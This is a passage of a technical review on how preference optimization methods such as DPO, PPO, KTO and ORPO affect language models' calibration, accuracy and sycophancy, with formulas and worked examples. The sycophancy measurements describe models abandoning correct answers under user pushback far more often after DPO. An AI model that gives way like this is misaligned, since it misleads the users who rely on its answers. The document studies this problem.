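# Do Preference Optimization Algorithms Differ in Their Effects on Truthfulness and Calibration?

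## The training methods and how truthfulness and calibration are measured

Preference optimization is a stage of language model training in which developers use examples of better and worse answers to make the better kind more probable. Algorithms for doing this include PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO. Models are often more helpful afterwards, but some also state falsehoods more confidently or abandon a correct answer as soon as a user objects. Researchers disagree about how much of this is due to the algorithm, the judgements the model learned from, or how strongly the developers optimized the model.

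### From base model to assistant

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and writes by drawing one token after another. A base model has been trained only to do this, on a very large body of text. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of why this training is not enough. If half of all people hold a misconception, a model should be able to recognize it but should not repeat it in half of its answers on the subject.

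Developers therefore train the base model further, usually in three stages. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) published a complete recipe of this kind in *Tülu 3*, along with the data and the saved model (checkpoint) from each stage. They started with Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further next-token training on example answers, and it used about 940,000 prompts. The second was preference optimization with DPO on about 354,000 preference pairs. A preference pair is two answers to one prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Some of the answers came from the SFT model itself, which makes them on-policy data, and others came from different models. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answer, for example to a mathematics problem, and the model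 earns a reward only if the answer passes. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later open model family, follows the same order.

Each stage introduces new data as well as a new objective. A difference between a model's SFT and DPO checkpoints could therefore come from either or both, and attributing it to the DPO loss requires a separate experiment.

### The objectives

In the formulas for all of these methods, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the chosen and rejected answers in a pair. The model in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y|x)$. The reference model gives it the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$. This model is a frozen checkpoint from which training starts, usually the SFT model. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over examples, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

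PPO-based RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, run with an algorithm named proximal policy optimization) has two steps. Developers first train a reward model $r_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$ of its own, to give each answer a score. They fit it to the preference pairs by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right].$$

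Behind this loss stands the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. In the second step the language model writes answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts $\theta$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

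The KL term is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the divergence is penalized. Without this penalty, training could push the model toward answers on which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

DPO, direct preference optimization, gets rid of the separate reward model by algebra. Rafailov and colleagues started from a known fact: the best possible solution to the objective above is

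$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But solving the equation for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can minimise directly on the pairs. Write $r_\theta(x,y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$ for the log-ratio of an answer, which is positive if training has made the answer more probable and negative if less. The loss is then

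$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\,r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\,\big]\Big)\Big].$$

At the start of training the two models are identical, so the quantity inside $\sigma$ is zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training makes the chosen answer ten times as probable as it was and the rejected answer a tenth as probable, the quantity inside $\sigma$ rises to 0.46 and the loss falls to 0.49. The loss depends only on the ratio between these two changes, so it would be the same if the chosen answer had dropped to half its original probability and the rejected answer to a two-hundredth.

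KTO does without pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, train on single answers, each with a label of desirable or undesirable. With $r_\theta$ the same log-ratio as in DPO, their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\right], \qquad v = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable.}\end{cases}$$

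The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much good and bad examples count, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever of the two applies. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the model and the reference model, so a good answer scores well only if training has raised its log-probability by more than the model's general drift. Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate $z_0$ roughly, by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch. Kahneman–Tversky optimization takes its name from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. The parameter $\beta$ controls how fast $v$ levels off. Because $v$ is flat at both ends, examples that the model already gets very right or very wrong hardly change it, which protects against mislabelled data but can lead the model to ignore hard but valid examples.

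ORPO, odds ratio preference optimization, folds preference training into SFT. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, had noticed a side effect of fine-tuning a small model on chosen answers alone: the rejected answers became more probable as well. Their remedy adds a penalty to the ordinary SFT loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log P_\theta(y_w|x) \;-\; \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_w|x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_l|x)}\right)\right], \qquad \text{odds}_\theta = \frac{P_\theta}{1-P_\theta}.$$

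$P_\theta$ is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, so longer answers are not penalized for their length. A $P_\theta$ of 0.8 gives odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The left-hand term is the SFT loss on the chosen answer, and $\lambda$ weights the preference term. Hong and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

Three relatives also turn up in the experiments:

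- IPO (identity preference optimization) replaces DPO's loss with a squared error that pulls the gap between the two log-ratios toward a fixed target. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the motive: DPO can end up with too little restraint and put all its probability on one answer.
- SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, proposed, drops the reference model, compares average log-probabilities per token, and adds a minimum margin by which the chosen answer should win.
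- GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is reinforcement learning without the extra network that PPO uses to estimate how good an answer ought to be. It scores each sampled answer against others to the same prompt, subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If one of four answers earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the good one gets about +1.73 and the others −0.58.

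| Method | Labels | Reference model | Answers it trains on | SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-based RLHF | pairs, through a reward model | yes | on-policy | no |
| DPO | pairs | yes | fixed set | no |
| KTO | single, good or bad | yes | fixed set | no |
| ORPO | pairs | no | fixed set | yes |
| IPO | pairs | yes | fixed set | no |
| SimPO | pairs | no | fixed set | no |
| GRPO | a score for each answer | yes | on-policy | no |

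DPO, KTO, ORPO, IPO and SimPO are all contrastive objectives, which raise the probability of some answers and lower that of others. The table gives their standard forms. The distinction between on-policy and fixed data is not sharp, because developers can sample the fixed set from the model they are about to train, as Lambert and colleagues did in part. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the source of the answers as "perhaps the most consequential design choice", since a model that learns from a fixed set gets no signal about answers missing from it.

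### Where the labels come from

AI feedback means preference labels or rewards that come from a model instead of a person. It is a source of labels that every algorithm in the table can use, although people sometimes list it beside DPO and PPO as if it were another method. In one set-up, for example, Meng and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt from the starting model and scored them with PairRM, a small ranking model. They labelled the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest as rejected, then used these labels to train models with DPO, IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO.

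In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used one set of machine-made labels for different training objectives. For each prompt, they labelled a larger teacher model's answer as preferred and the dataset's original answer as dispreferred. They used these pairs for DPO, ORPO and the reward models. For KTO they split each pair into one good and one bad example, and for SFT they kept only the preferred answer.

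DPO is a training objective and AI feedback is a source of labels, so a fair test changes one while holding the other fixed. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compares two sets of labels by using each to train a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model with DPO. In one set, GPT-4.1 selected the pairs from the output of 23 models. In the other, a large model always wrote the chosen answer and a tiny one wrote the rejected answer. The two trained models differed markedly in how often they gave in to users. Both sets of labels were machine-made, so different kinds of AI feedback can have different effects even under the same algorithm.

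The same caution applies to RLVR. It is named for the source of its reward, an automatic check, and can use either PPO or GRPO for optimisation. *DéjàQ* (2026) writes the RLVR objective in the same form as the PPO-based RLHF objective, with a reward of 0 or 1 in place of the reward model's score.

### Accuracy, calibration, sycophancy and hedging

"Truthfulness" covers at least four things that a training method might change.

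Factual accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Sycophantic agreement means giving up a correct answer or endorsing a false claim to agree with the user. Hedging means expressing doubt in the wording of an answer, and ranges from saying "I think" to declining to answer.

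These can move in different directions. To measure sycophantic agreement, Blank and colleagues put multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, to a model and then pushed back on its answer with lines like "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". They used eleven versions of the pushback and counted how often the model switched to a wrong option. For the test they picked 1,000 questions that every model in the study answers correctly at first. The Olmo 3 model gave way in 12% of cases after SFT and in 32% after DPO. An accuracy test on those same questions would have shown a perfect score both times. (The selection guarantees that score, so the result says nothing about whether DPO changed the model's accuracy elsewhere.)

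The same training can move scores on two accuracy benchmarks in opposite directions. In Lambert and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model, the DPO stage raised the score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, from 55.7 to 67.9. It lowered the score on PopQA, which tests plain facts about people and things, many of them obscure, from 48.6 to 46.3. TruthfulQA has weaknesses as a measure of factual knowledge, but a reader who saw only that score would have concluded that DPO made the model much more truthful.

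Most accuracy scores do not distinguish a wrong answer from an admission of uncertainty. Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly, but one guesses wrongly on the other 40 while the second replies "I don't know." Most benchmarks give both a score of 60, although the second model is plainly safer to rely on. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that this scoring makes a blind guess strictly better than an honest abstention, and that training to maximise the score will favour guessing. More hedging is not always better, however, because a model that expresses doubt about everything gives users no way to tell which answers are reliable.

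### Expected calibration error and AUROC

To measure calibration, researchers need two things for every answer, a confidence between 0 and 1 and a verdict of right or wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into $M$ groups by confidence, often ten, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

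$B_m$ is the $m$-th group and $|B_m|$ the number of answers in it, $N$ is the total number of answers, $\text{acc}$ is the share of the group that is right, and $\text{conf}$ is the group's average confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and its answers fall into three groups:

| Answers | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
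| 30 | 0.70 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

The ECE is 0.165. Most of it comes from the top group, where the model is badly overconfident. In the bottom group, the model is slightly underconfident. Because the formula takes absolute values, the ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. It also depends on where the researcher sets the boundaries between groups.

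AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means that confidence separates right from wrong answers perfectly, and 0.5 means that it does no better than chance. If every answer in the table has exactly its group's average confidence, the AUROC is about 0.60.

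Changing the three confidence levels to 0.70, 0.60 and 0.45, to match the accuracies, lowers the ECE to zero. The AUROC stays at 0.60 because the order of the answers has not changed. If the model instead reports 0.62, its overall accuracy, for every answer, its ECE is again zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 and its confidence can't help pick out mistakes. A model can therefore have a low ECE even when its confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones, and a good AUROC even when its confidence is far too high. Some studies add the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). It penalises both kinds of failure and is a proper loss, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the stated probabilities equal the true ones.

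Developers seldom report how well calibrated their models are. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and OLMo 3, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 did include them.

### Three ways to read a model's confidence

All these measures presuppose a confidence score, and a language model offers more than one.

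Token confidence is calculated from the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of its answer. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, use the geometric mean of these probabilities and define a confident error as a wrong answer with a mean of 0.95 or more. To measure semantic confidence, researchers ask the same question many times, group the answers by meaning, and calculate the share that agree. Verbalised confidence is the model's own statement, when asked, of how sure it is, such as "I am 80% sure".

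An invented example shows how much the three can differ. A model answers a question about Australia with "The capital is Canberra", giving the four words (one token each, for simplicity) probabilities of 0.90, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.60. The geometric mean is 0.85 because the first three words are easy to predict, although "Canberra" itself has a probability of only 0.60. In ten new samples, the model names Canberra six times and Sydney four times, so its semantic confidence is 0.6. When asked how sure it is, the model replies "95%".

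The disagreement has several causes. Token probabilities reflect uncertainty about both the answer and its phrasing, so a model that is certain of the answer may still spread its probability over a dozen wordings. Sampling answers and grouping them by meaning removes that problem, but the result depends on how much randomness the researcher allows in the sampling. A model generates a stated percentage the same way it generates other text, and the percentage shifts with the wording of the question. Still, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite work in which the stated confidence of instruction-tuned models was sometimes better calibrated than their token probabilities.

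Measures based on repeated sampling can fail too. Huang and colleagues tested whether semantic entropy, which measures how widely repeated answers vary in meaning, could detect wrong answers. Its AUROC was 0.78 in base models but 0.51, barely above chance, in the tuned versions. When the researchers sampled ten new answers to each question on which a tuned model had made a confident error, the model repeatedly gave the same false name in 68.4% of cases. Token confidence and semantic confidence are then both high even though the answer is wrong.

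Which measure of confidence matters depends on who uses it. A chat user sees only the text, so they can judge the model's confidence only from hedging and stated percentages. Software that passes doubtful cases to a human reviewer can use token probabilities if the developer exposes them.

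## What theory predicts about each objective

The next-token training loss favours calibrated probabilities even without an explicit calibration term, but most preference objectives lack this property. Theory therefore gives a reason to expect good calibration from base models and SFT, and several reasons, some stronger than others, to expect preference optimization to disturb it.

### Why next-token training favours calibration

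The next-token loss is cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the text that actually followed. This is a proper loss, meaning that its average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies. Suppose 70% of texts answer a question with A and 30% with B. A model that gives A a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61, the lowest possible. Raising that probability to 0.9 slightly lowers the loss when A comes up but greatly raises it when B does, so the average rises to 0.76.

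That explanation is incomplete, because no real model reaches the minimum of its loss, and the loss applies to tokens, whereas users care about meanings. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives an argument that requires much less than a perfect model. It measures semantic confidence, the probability a model gives to the largest group of answers that share a meaning. It then considers a narrow set of adjustments. Each one takes all the questions on which the model has a given semantic confidence, multiplies the probability of every wording in the largest group by the same factor, and renormalises. The paper proves that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no such adjustment lowers its loss, a condition it calls local loss optimality.

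If a model is 70% confident in its answers to a set of questions but only 60% of those answers are right, lowering its confidence to 60% and spreading the difference across the other answers reduces the loss by about 0.02 per question. Because such a simple change reduces the loss, the model was not locally optimal. If 70% of its answers had been right, no rescaling would have helped.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove this equivalence in full, along with an approximate version in which nearly calibrated models are nearly optimal. The rest of their argument is less secure. They assume that pretraining leaves no easy improvement unused, which a proof about a related setting only partly supports. They also need the adjustments to be easy for a model that writes one token at a time. They prove that a small circuit could compute the adjusted probabilities if the model already had simple access, at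 each step, to its chance of ending up in the top group, but training may not find such a circuit. Their combined claim, which they label a heuristic, is that cross-entropy training produces calibration over meanings when the model can predict from the question alone how its own answers will be distributed.

They tested the heuristic on Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they trained a small add-on to predict the spread of the model's final answers to a school mathematics problem from the problem alone. Models whose add-on predicted this well were also better calibrated. The heuristic also accounts for an exception, which is that base models are poorly calibrated on mathematics when they reason step by step before answering. A model in the middle of a long calculation usually cannot predict the result.

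The equivalence requires a proper loss, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or RLVR. Nakkiran and colleagues add that it does not rule calibration out either, so the theory does not predict that preference optimization does harm. SFT keeps the cross-entropy loss, so the theory still applies to it, provided that the example answers are representative of the task, as Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) explain in *Know When You're Wrong*.

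### The optimum that PPO and DPO share

For PPO-based RLHF and DPO, theory can go further, because the best possible solution has a formula: the $\pi^*$ from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO, proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$. Substituting it into the RLHF objective for one prompt and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

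The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$. The second is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only maximum. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) calls it an exponential tilt of the reference model, and DPO has the same target if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. For two answers A and B, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, write the result in a more convenient form:

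$$\log\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} + \frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\beta}.$$

Tuning adds the reward gap between two answers, divided by $\beta$, to their log-odds. Suppose the reference model splits its probability 70/30 between A and B, and A's reward is higher by 1. At $\beta = 0.5$, the odds of A grow by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, and the split becomes 94.5/5.5. At $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, which leaves B with 0.002%. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that under a KL penalty every answer the reference model could give keeps some probability, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. This guarantee can be weak, because the remaining probability can be as small as B's 0.002%.

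The effect on calibration depends on which answers the reward favours. If the reference model is calibrated on many questions with this 70/30 split, A is right on 70% of them. If the reward always favours the likelier answer, tuning at $\beta = 0.5$ raises confidence to 94.5% while accuracy stays at 70%. If the reward always favours the correct answer, B's probability rises from 30% to 76% on the questions where B is correct. The model's top answer is then always right, but its average confidence is 89%, so it is underconfident. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) states more generally that whether the optimum is more concentrated than the spread of human answers depends on the reward, the reference model and the human answers.

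The sharpening can be undone in one special case, when the reward is proportional to log-probability, $r = c\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Then $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1+c/\beta}$, which is the reference distribution at a different temperature. The answers keep their order, and a single temperature adjustment restores their original probabilities. In the example above the power is 3.36, so a temperature of 3.36 brings 94.5/5.5 back to 70/30. For answers longer than one token the match is only approximate, because temperature acts on each token separately. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues corrected most of an RLHF model's miscalibration with a single temperature, which suggests that its training had come close to this case.

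Other rewards change the model's probabilities in ways that no single temperature can correct on every question. If the reward gap is 1 on every question, regardless of the model's initial confidence, then a 55/45 split becomes 90/10 at $\beta = 0.5$. The temperature that restored the first question brings this split back only to 66/34.

The formula also shows how much a poor reference model can limit truthfulness. Suppose the reference model repeats a misconception 99% of the time and gives the true answer 1% of the time, while 73% of judges prefer the truth (a reward gap of 1). At $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy gives the true answer only 7% of the time. With plentiful Bradley–Terry preferences, DPO's loss has its minimum at the same 7%, so Yang and colleagues seem to overstate the case when they argue from such examples that DPO and RLHF stop being equivalent when the reference model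 is poor. Still, both methods can leave a misconception in place even when most judges prefer the truth.

### DPO's ever-widening margin

All of this concerns where training would end if it ran to completion. For DPO there may be no such place. Let $\Delta = r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)$ be the margin, the gap between the two log-ratios in DPO's loss. The slope of the loss for one pair is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta),$$

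which is negative for every finite margin, so the loss always falls a little further if the margin widens. At $\beta = 0.1$ the slope is −0.05 at the start of training and −0.0007 at a margin of 50. It fades quickly but never reaches zero.

Huang and colleagues base a theorem on this slope. They consider a preference pair about a fact the reference model has not learned, so it assigns both answers about the same small probability. In their account, nothing then stops the gap between the two answers from widening, and training pushes the probability of the preferred answer's first token toward 1 whether or not that answer is true.

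The conclusion depends on all the labels for a pair agreeing. If 80% of judges prefer $y_w$ and the data include the dissenters, the average loss is lowest at $\beta\Delta = \log 4$, a margin of about 14 at $\beta = 0.1$, and rises past that point. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the general version, that a finite best reward exists whenever every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. In real datasets most pairs have only one label, so the observed probability is usually 0 or 1. For such data, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) proved in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that the margin goes to infinity at every $\beta$, provided that no answer appears in two pairs and the model can set each answer's probability separately. They add that a larger $\beta$ only slows this growth.

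However, a wide margin does not have to mean high confidence, because the margin can grow even while both answers lose probability. On this point, Huang and colleagues' proof does not fully support their theorem. Fisch and colleagues show that the perfect solutions to DPO's loss include models that give the chosen answers almost no probability and put nearly all of it on answers absent from the data. DPO has no built-in stopping point, but that alone doesn't determine which answer, if any, a model becomes sure of.

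Reward models have the same weakness because their loss has the same form: for a pair with one label, it is minimised by an infinite reward gap. Fisch and colleagues argue that a separate reward model is easier to restrain, because developers can regularise it before using it to train a language model.

In practice, developers stop training long before the margin becomes infinite, and $\beta$, the learning rate and the number of epochs (passes through the data) determine how large it grows. Huang and colleagues measured a related quantity on factual questions, the gap between the two highest logits (the raw scores behind the probabilities) at the first token of the answer. In a Mistral-7B model, the gap averaged 3.61 before DPO, 3.92 after one epoch and 4.51 after ten. A gap of 3.61 makes the top token 37 times as probable as the runner-up, and a gap of 4.51 makes it 91 times as probable.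 After a single epoch, the gap was 3.79 at $\beta = 0.2$, 3.90 at 0.1 and 4.07 at 0.05. The gap therefore grew with more epochs and with smaller $\beta$, as predicted. Qwen3-8B, however, showed no runaway growth, which the theorem alone would not predict.

### Answers outside the preference data

PPO and DPO also differ in how they treat answers that no judge has compared. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, prove that every solution PPO can reach also minimises DPO's loss, but that PPO cannot reach every solution that minimises DPO's loss. In their counterexample, the reference model gives three possible answers probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0%, and the data contain only one comparison, in which the first answer beats the second. If $a$ and $b$ are the tuned model's probabilities for those two answers, DPO's loss is $\log(1+(b/a)^\beta)$, which is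 zero when $b = 0$. A model that gives the three answers 10%, 0% and 90% therefore minimises the loss. PPO cannot produce this model, because its optimum multiplies each answer's reference probability by some factor, which leaves the third answer at 0%.

Real language models give every answer some probability, so PPO's protection is only partial. If the third answer starts at one in a million and the reward model overrates it by 1.4, then at $\beta = 0.1$ its odds grow by a factor of about 1.2 million. PPO's advantage comes from computing the KL penalty on answers that the model currently writes, so it depends on how strong the penalty is. In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight answers, Xu and colleagues found that DPO raised the probability of an answer outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. Their reward model also overrated some answers outside the data, but PPO kept the probabilities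 of those answers low.

According to Raheja and Pochhi, DPO's implicit KL constraint holds at the optimum but does not restrain the model during training. They also cite a theorem by Song and colleagues that, to be sure of finding the best model, offline contrastive methods need data covering whatever any candidate model might write, whereas on-policy methods need coverage only of what the best model would write. These results support a firm prediction that fixed data leave DPO's behaviour on unseen answers less determined, but they don't show whether probability will go to true answers or false ones.

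### Where the objectives should part

A hypothetical example shows the other differences. A question has two one-token answers, A and B, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 70% and 30%. Judges compare the two many times and prefer A in 70% of the comparisons. The table shows what A's probability would be if developers could fully minimize each objective, both in this case and if every judge preferred A. The calculation uses $\beta = 0.1$ for DPO, PPO, IPO and KTO, $\lambda = 0.1$ for ORPO, equal weights for good and bad examples in KTO, and $\beta = 2$ with a minimum margin of 1 for SimPO.

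| Objective | 70% of labels favour A | All labels favour A |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the chosen answers | 70% | approaches 100% |
| ORPO | 68% | approaches 100% |
| SimPO | 67% | approaches 100% |
| IPO | 94.5% | 99.7% |
| DPO and PPO-based RLHF | 99.99% | approaches 100% |
| KTO | approaches 100% | approaches 100% |

When the labels disagree, the objectives lead to very different probabilities. DPO and PPO turn a 70% win rate into a reward gap of 0.85, multiply it by ten because $\beta$ is 0.1, and add it to log-odds that already favoured A. With $\beta = 1$, they would give A a probability of 84%, so the strength of the penalty matters at least as much as the choice of algorithm. When the labels all agree, almost all the objectives, including SFT, converge on certainty. Most real pairs have one label each, which puts them nearer the right-hand column unless the model generalises across similar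 pairs with conflicting labels.

ORPO stays close to the label frequencies because its SFT term is a proper loss and makes up the larger part of the objective when the odds-ratio term has a weight of 0.1, as Hong and colleagues chose. Huang and colleagues give another reason to expect an SFT term to limit overconfidence. Its gradient shrinks in proportion to $1-p$ as a token becomes predictable, and human phrasing varies enough to keep typical probabilities at around 0.60 to 0.85. ORPO should therefore produce less overconfidence than DPO, although this prediction rests on reasoning about the parts of the loss, and no theorem covers the whole. The prediction also concerns only agreement with the labels, which record whether judges prefer an answer, not whether it is true.

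IPO's squared error limits the margin, since the loss rises again once the margin overshoots its target. This is the firmest prediction about any of these objectives. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports a synthetic experiment in which DPO overfitted and IPO could avoid the problem. But the limit can be too loose to matter. With the survey's target of ½, the margin at $\beta = 0.1$ can reach 5, enough to multiply the odds of the chosen answer by 148. Raheja and Pochhi write the target as 1, which doubles the permitted margin. The limit also applies only to the ratio between two answers, so it does not determine how much probability goes to a third.

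KTO's flattening value function probably does little to limit confidence on examples the model already gets right, because DPO's loss flattens almost equally there. For a good answer far above the reference point, at $\beta(r_\theta - z_0) = 5$, KTO's slope is 0.0066 (leaving out constant factors), while DPO's slope at $\beta\Delta = 5$ is 0.0067. The objectives differ at −5, where the slope is still 0.0066 in KTO but 0.993 in DPO. When labels conflict, with 70 marking A as good and 30 marking it as bad, KTO's objective favours raising A's probability whenever it is below 1. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect $\beta$ to act in practice much as it does in DPO. The prediction that KTO produces high confidence is tentative, because no paper in this literature proves a theorem about its calibration and the reference point moves as the model drifts in real training.

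The direction of SimPO's effect is the least certain prediction in this section. Huang and colleagues show that SimPO's loss, like DPO's, never flattens out, and they expect the lack of a reference model to worsen overconfidence because nothing keeps the tuned model close to its starting probabilities. That is plausible when labels agree, but when they conflict, dropping the reference model can just as easily lower confidence, because the labels no longer add to a preference the model already had. The 67% in the table depends heavily on the chosen settings, and $\beta = 1$ would have given 81%.

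On-policy reinforcement learning, whether with PPO or GRPO, should sharpen a model more directly, because it raises the probability of whatever earns more reward. Xie and colleagues argue that many updates turn even a slight advantage into near certainty. Their argument is informal and leaves out the KL penalty, which would stop the process at the shared optimum. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure toward collapse to the expected-reward objective itself. According to the paper, the KL penalty "merely opposes this pressure", and developers have to tune it well to prevent collapse.

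Rewarding correctness does not remove the problem. According to *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), RLVR on whole answers teaches a model to be nearly certain on its training problems. The certainty carries over to new problems because a model's logits change gradually from one problem to a similar one. But correctness can change abruptly, so some of the new answers are confidently wrong. From this argument we can predict fairly firmly that a model will be overconfident on unfamiliar problems when the penalty is weak or absent, but not by how much.

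### How large the effects should be

Theory cannot predict the size of these effects. The formulas describe losses at their minimum and often assume that the model can set each answer's probability independently. Real training stops after a few epochs, and every update changes weights that also affect the answers to all other questions. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* divides a tuned model's excess concentration into one part due to the objective's optimum and another due to limited data, limited capacity and incomplete optimization, but measuring the total does not separate the two.

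The formulas above also don't predict how much of a margin learned on one kind of text will carry over to another, and few factual questions resemble anything in the preference data. Huang and colleagues trained the same Mistral model with DPO for one epoch on 3,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of answers with AI ratings, and separately on 3,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues. Both runs used the same $\beta$. With UltraFeedback, the margin on the training pairs peaked at 36.7, but the first-token gap on factual questions rose by only 0.29. With HH-RLHF, the margin peaked at 9.0 and the gap rose by only 0.06.

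## Calibration measured at successive stages of released models

Theory does not establish how much each stage of training disturbs calibration. If developers save a checkpoint before and after a stage, researchers can measure its effect by asking both the same questions.

### GPT-4 and an early Anthropic model

The best-known measurement of this kind is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI put part of MMLU to GPT-4 before and after post-training and took the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D as the model's confidence in each option. The ECE was 0.007 before and 0.074 after, roughly a tenfold rise. The model had not become worse at exams, since both versions did equally well on multiple-choice questions on average. It had also become better at avoiding common misconceptions. On TruthfulQA the base model barely beat the older GPT-3.5, while the post-trained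 model beat it by a wide margin. (OpenAI did not check whether any TruthfulQA questions were in its post-training data.)

The second plot is labeled "ppo", but the two plots are weak evidence against PPO in particular. OpenAI did not disclose its training data or the details of its method, and it published no plot for a checkpoint between the two. Any SFT before PPO could have caused some or all of the rise.

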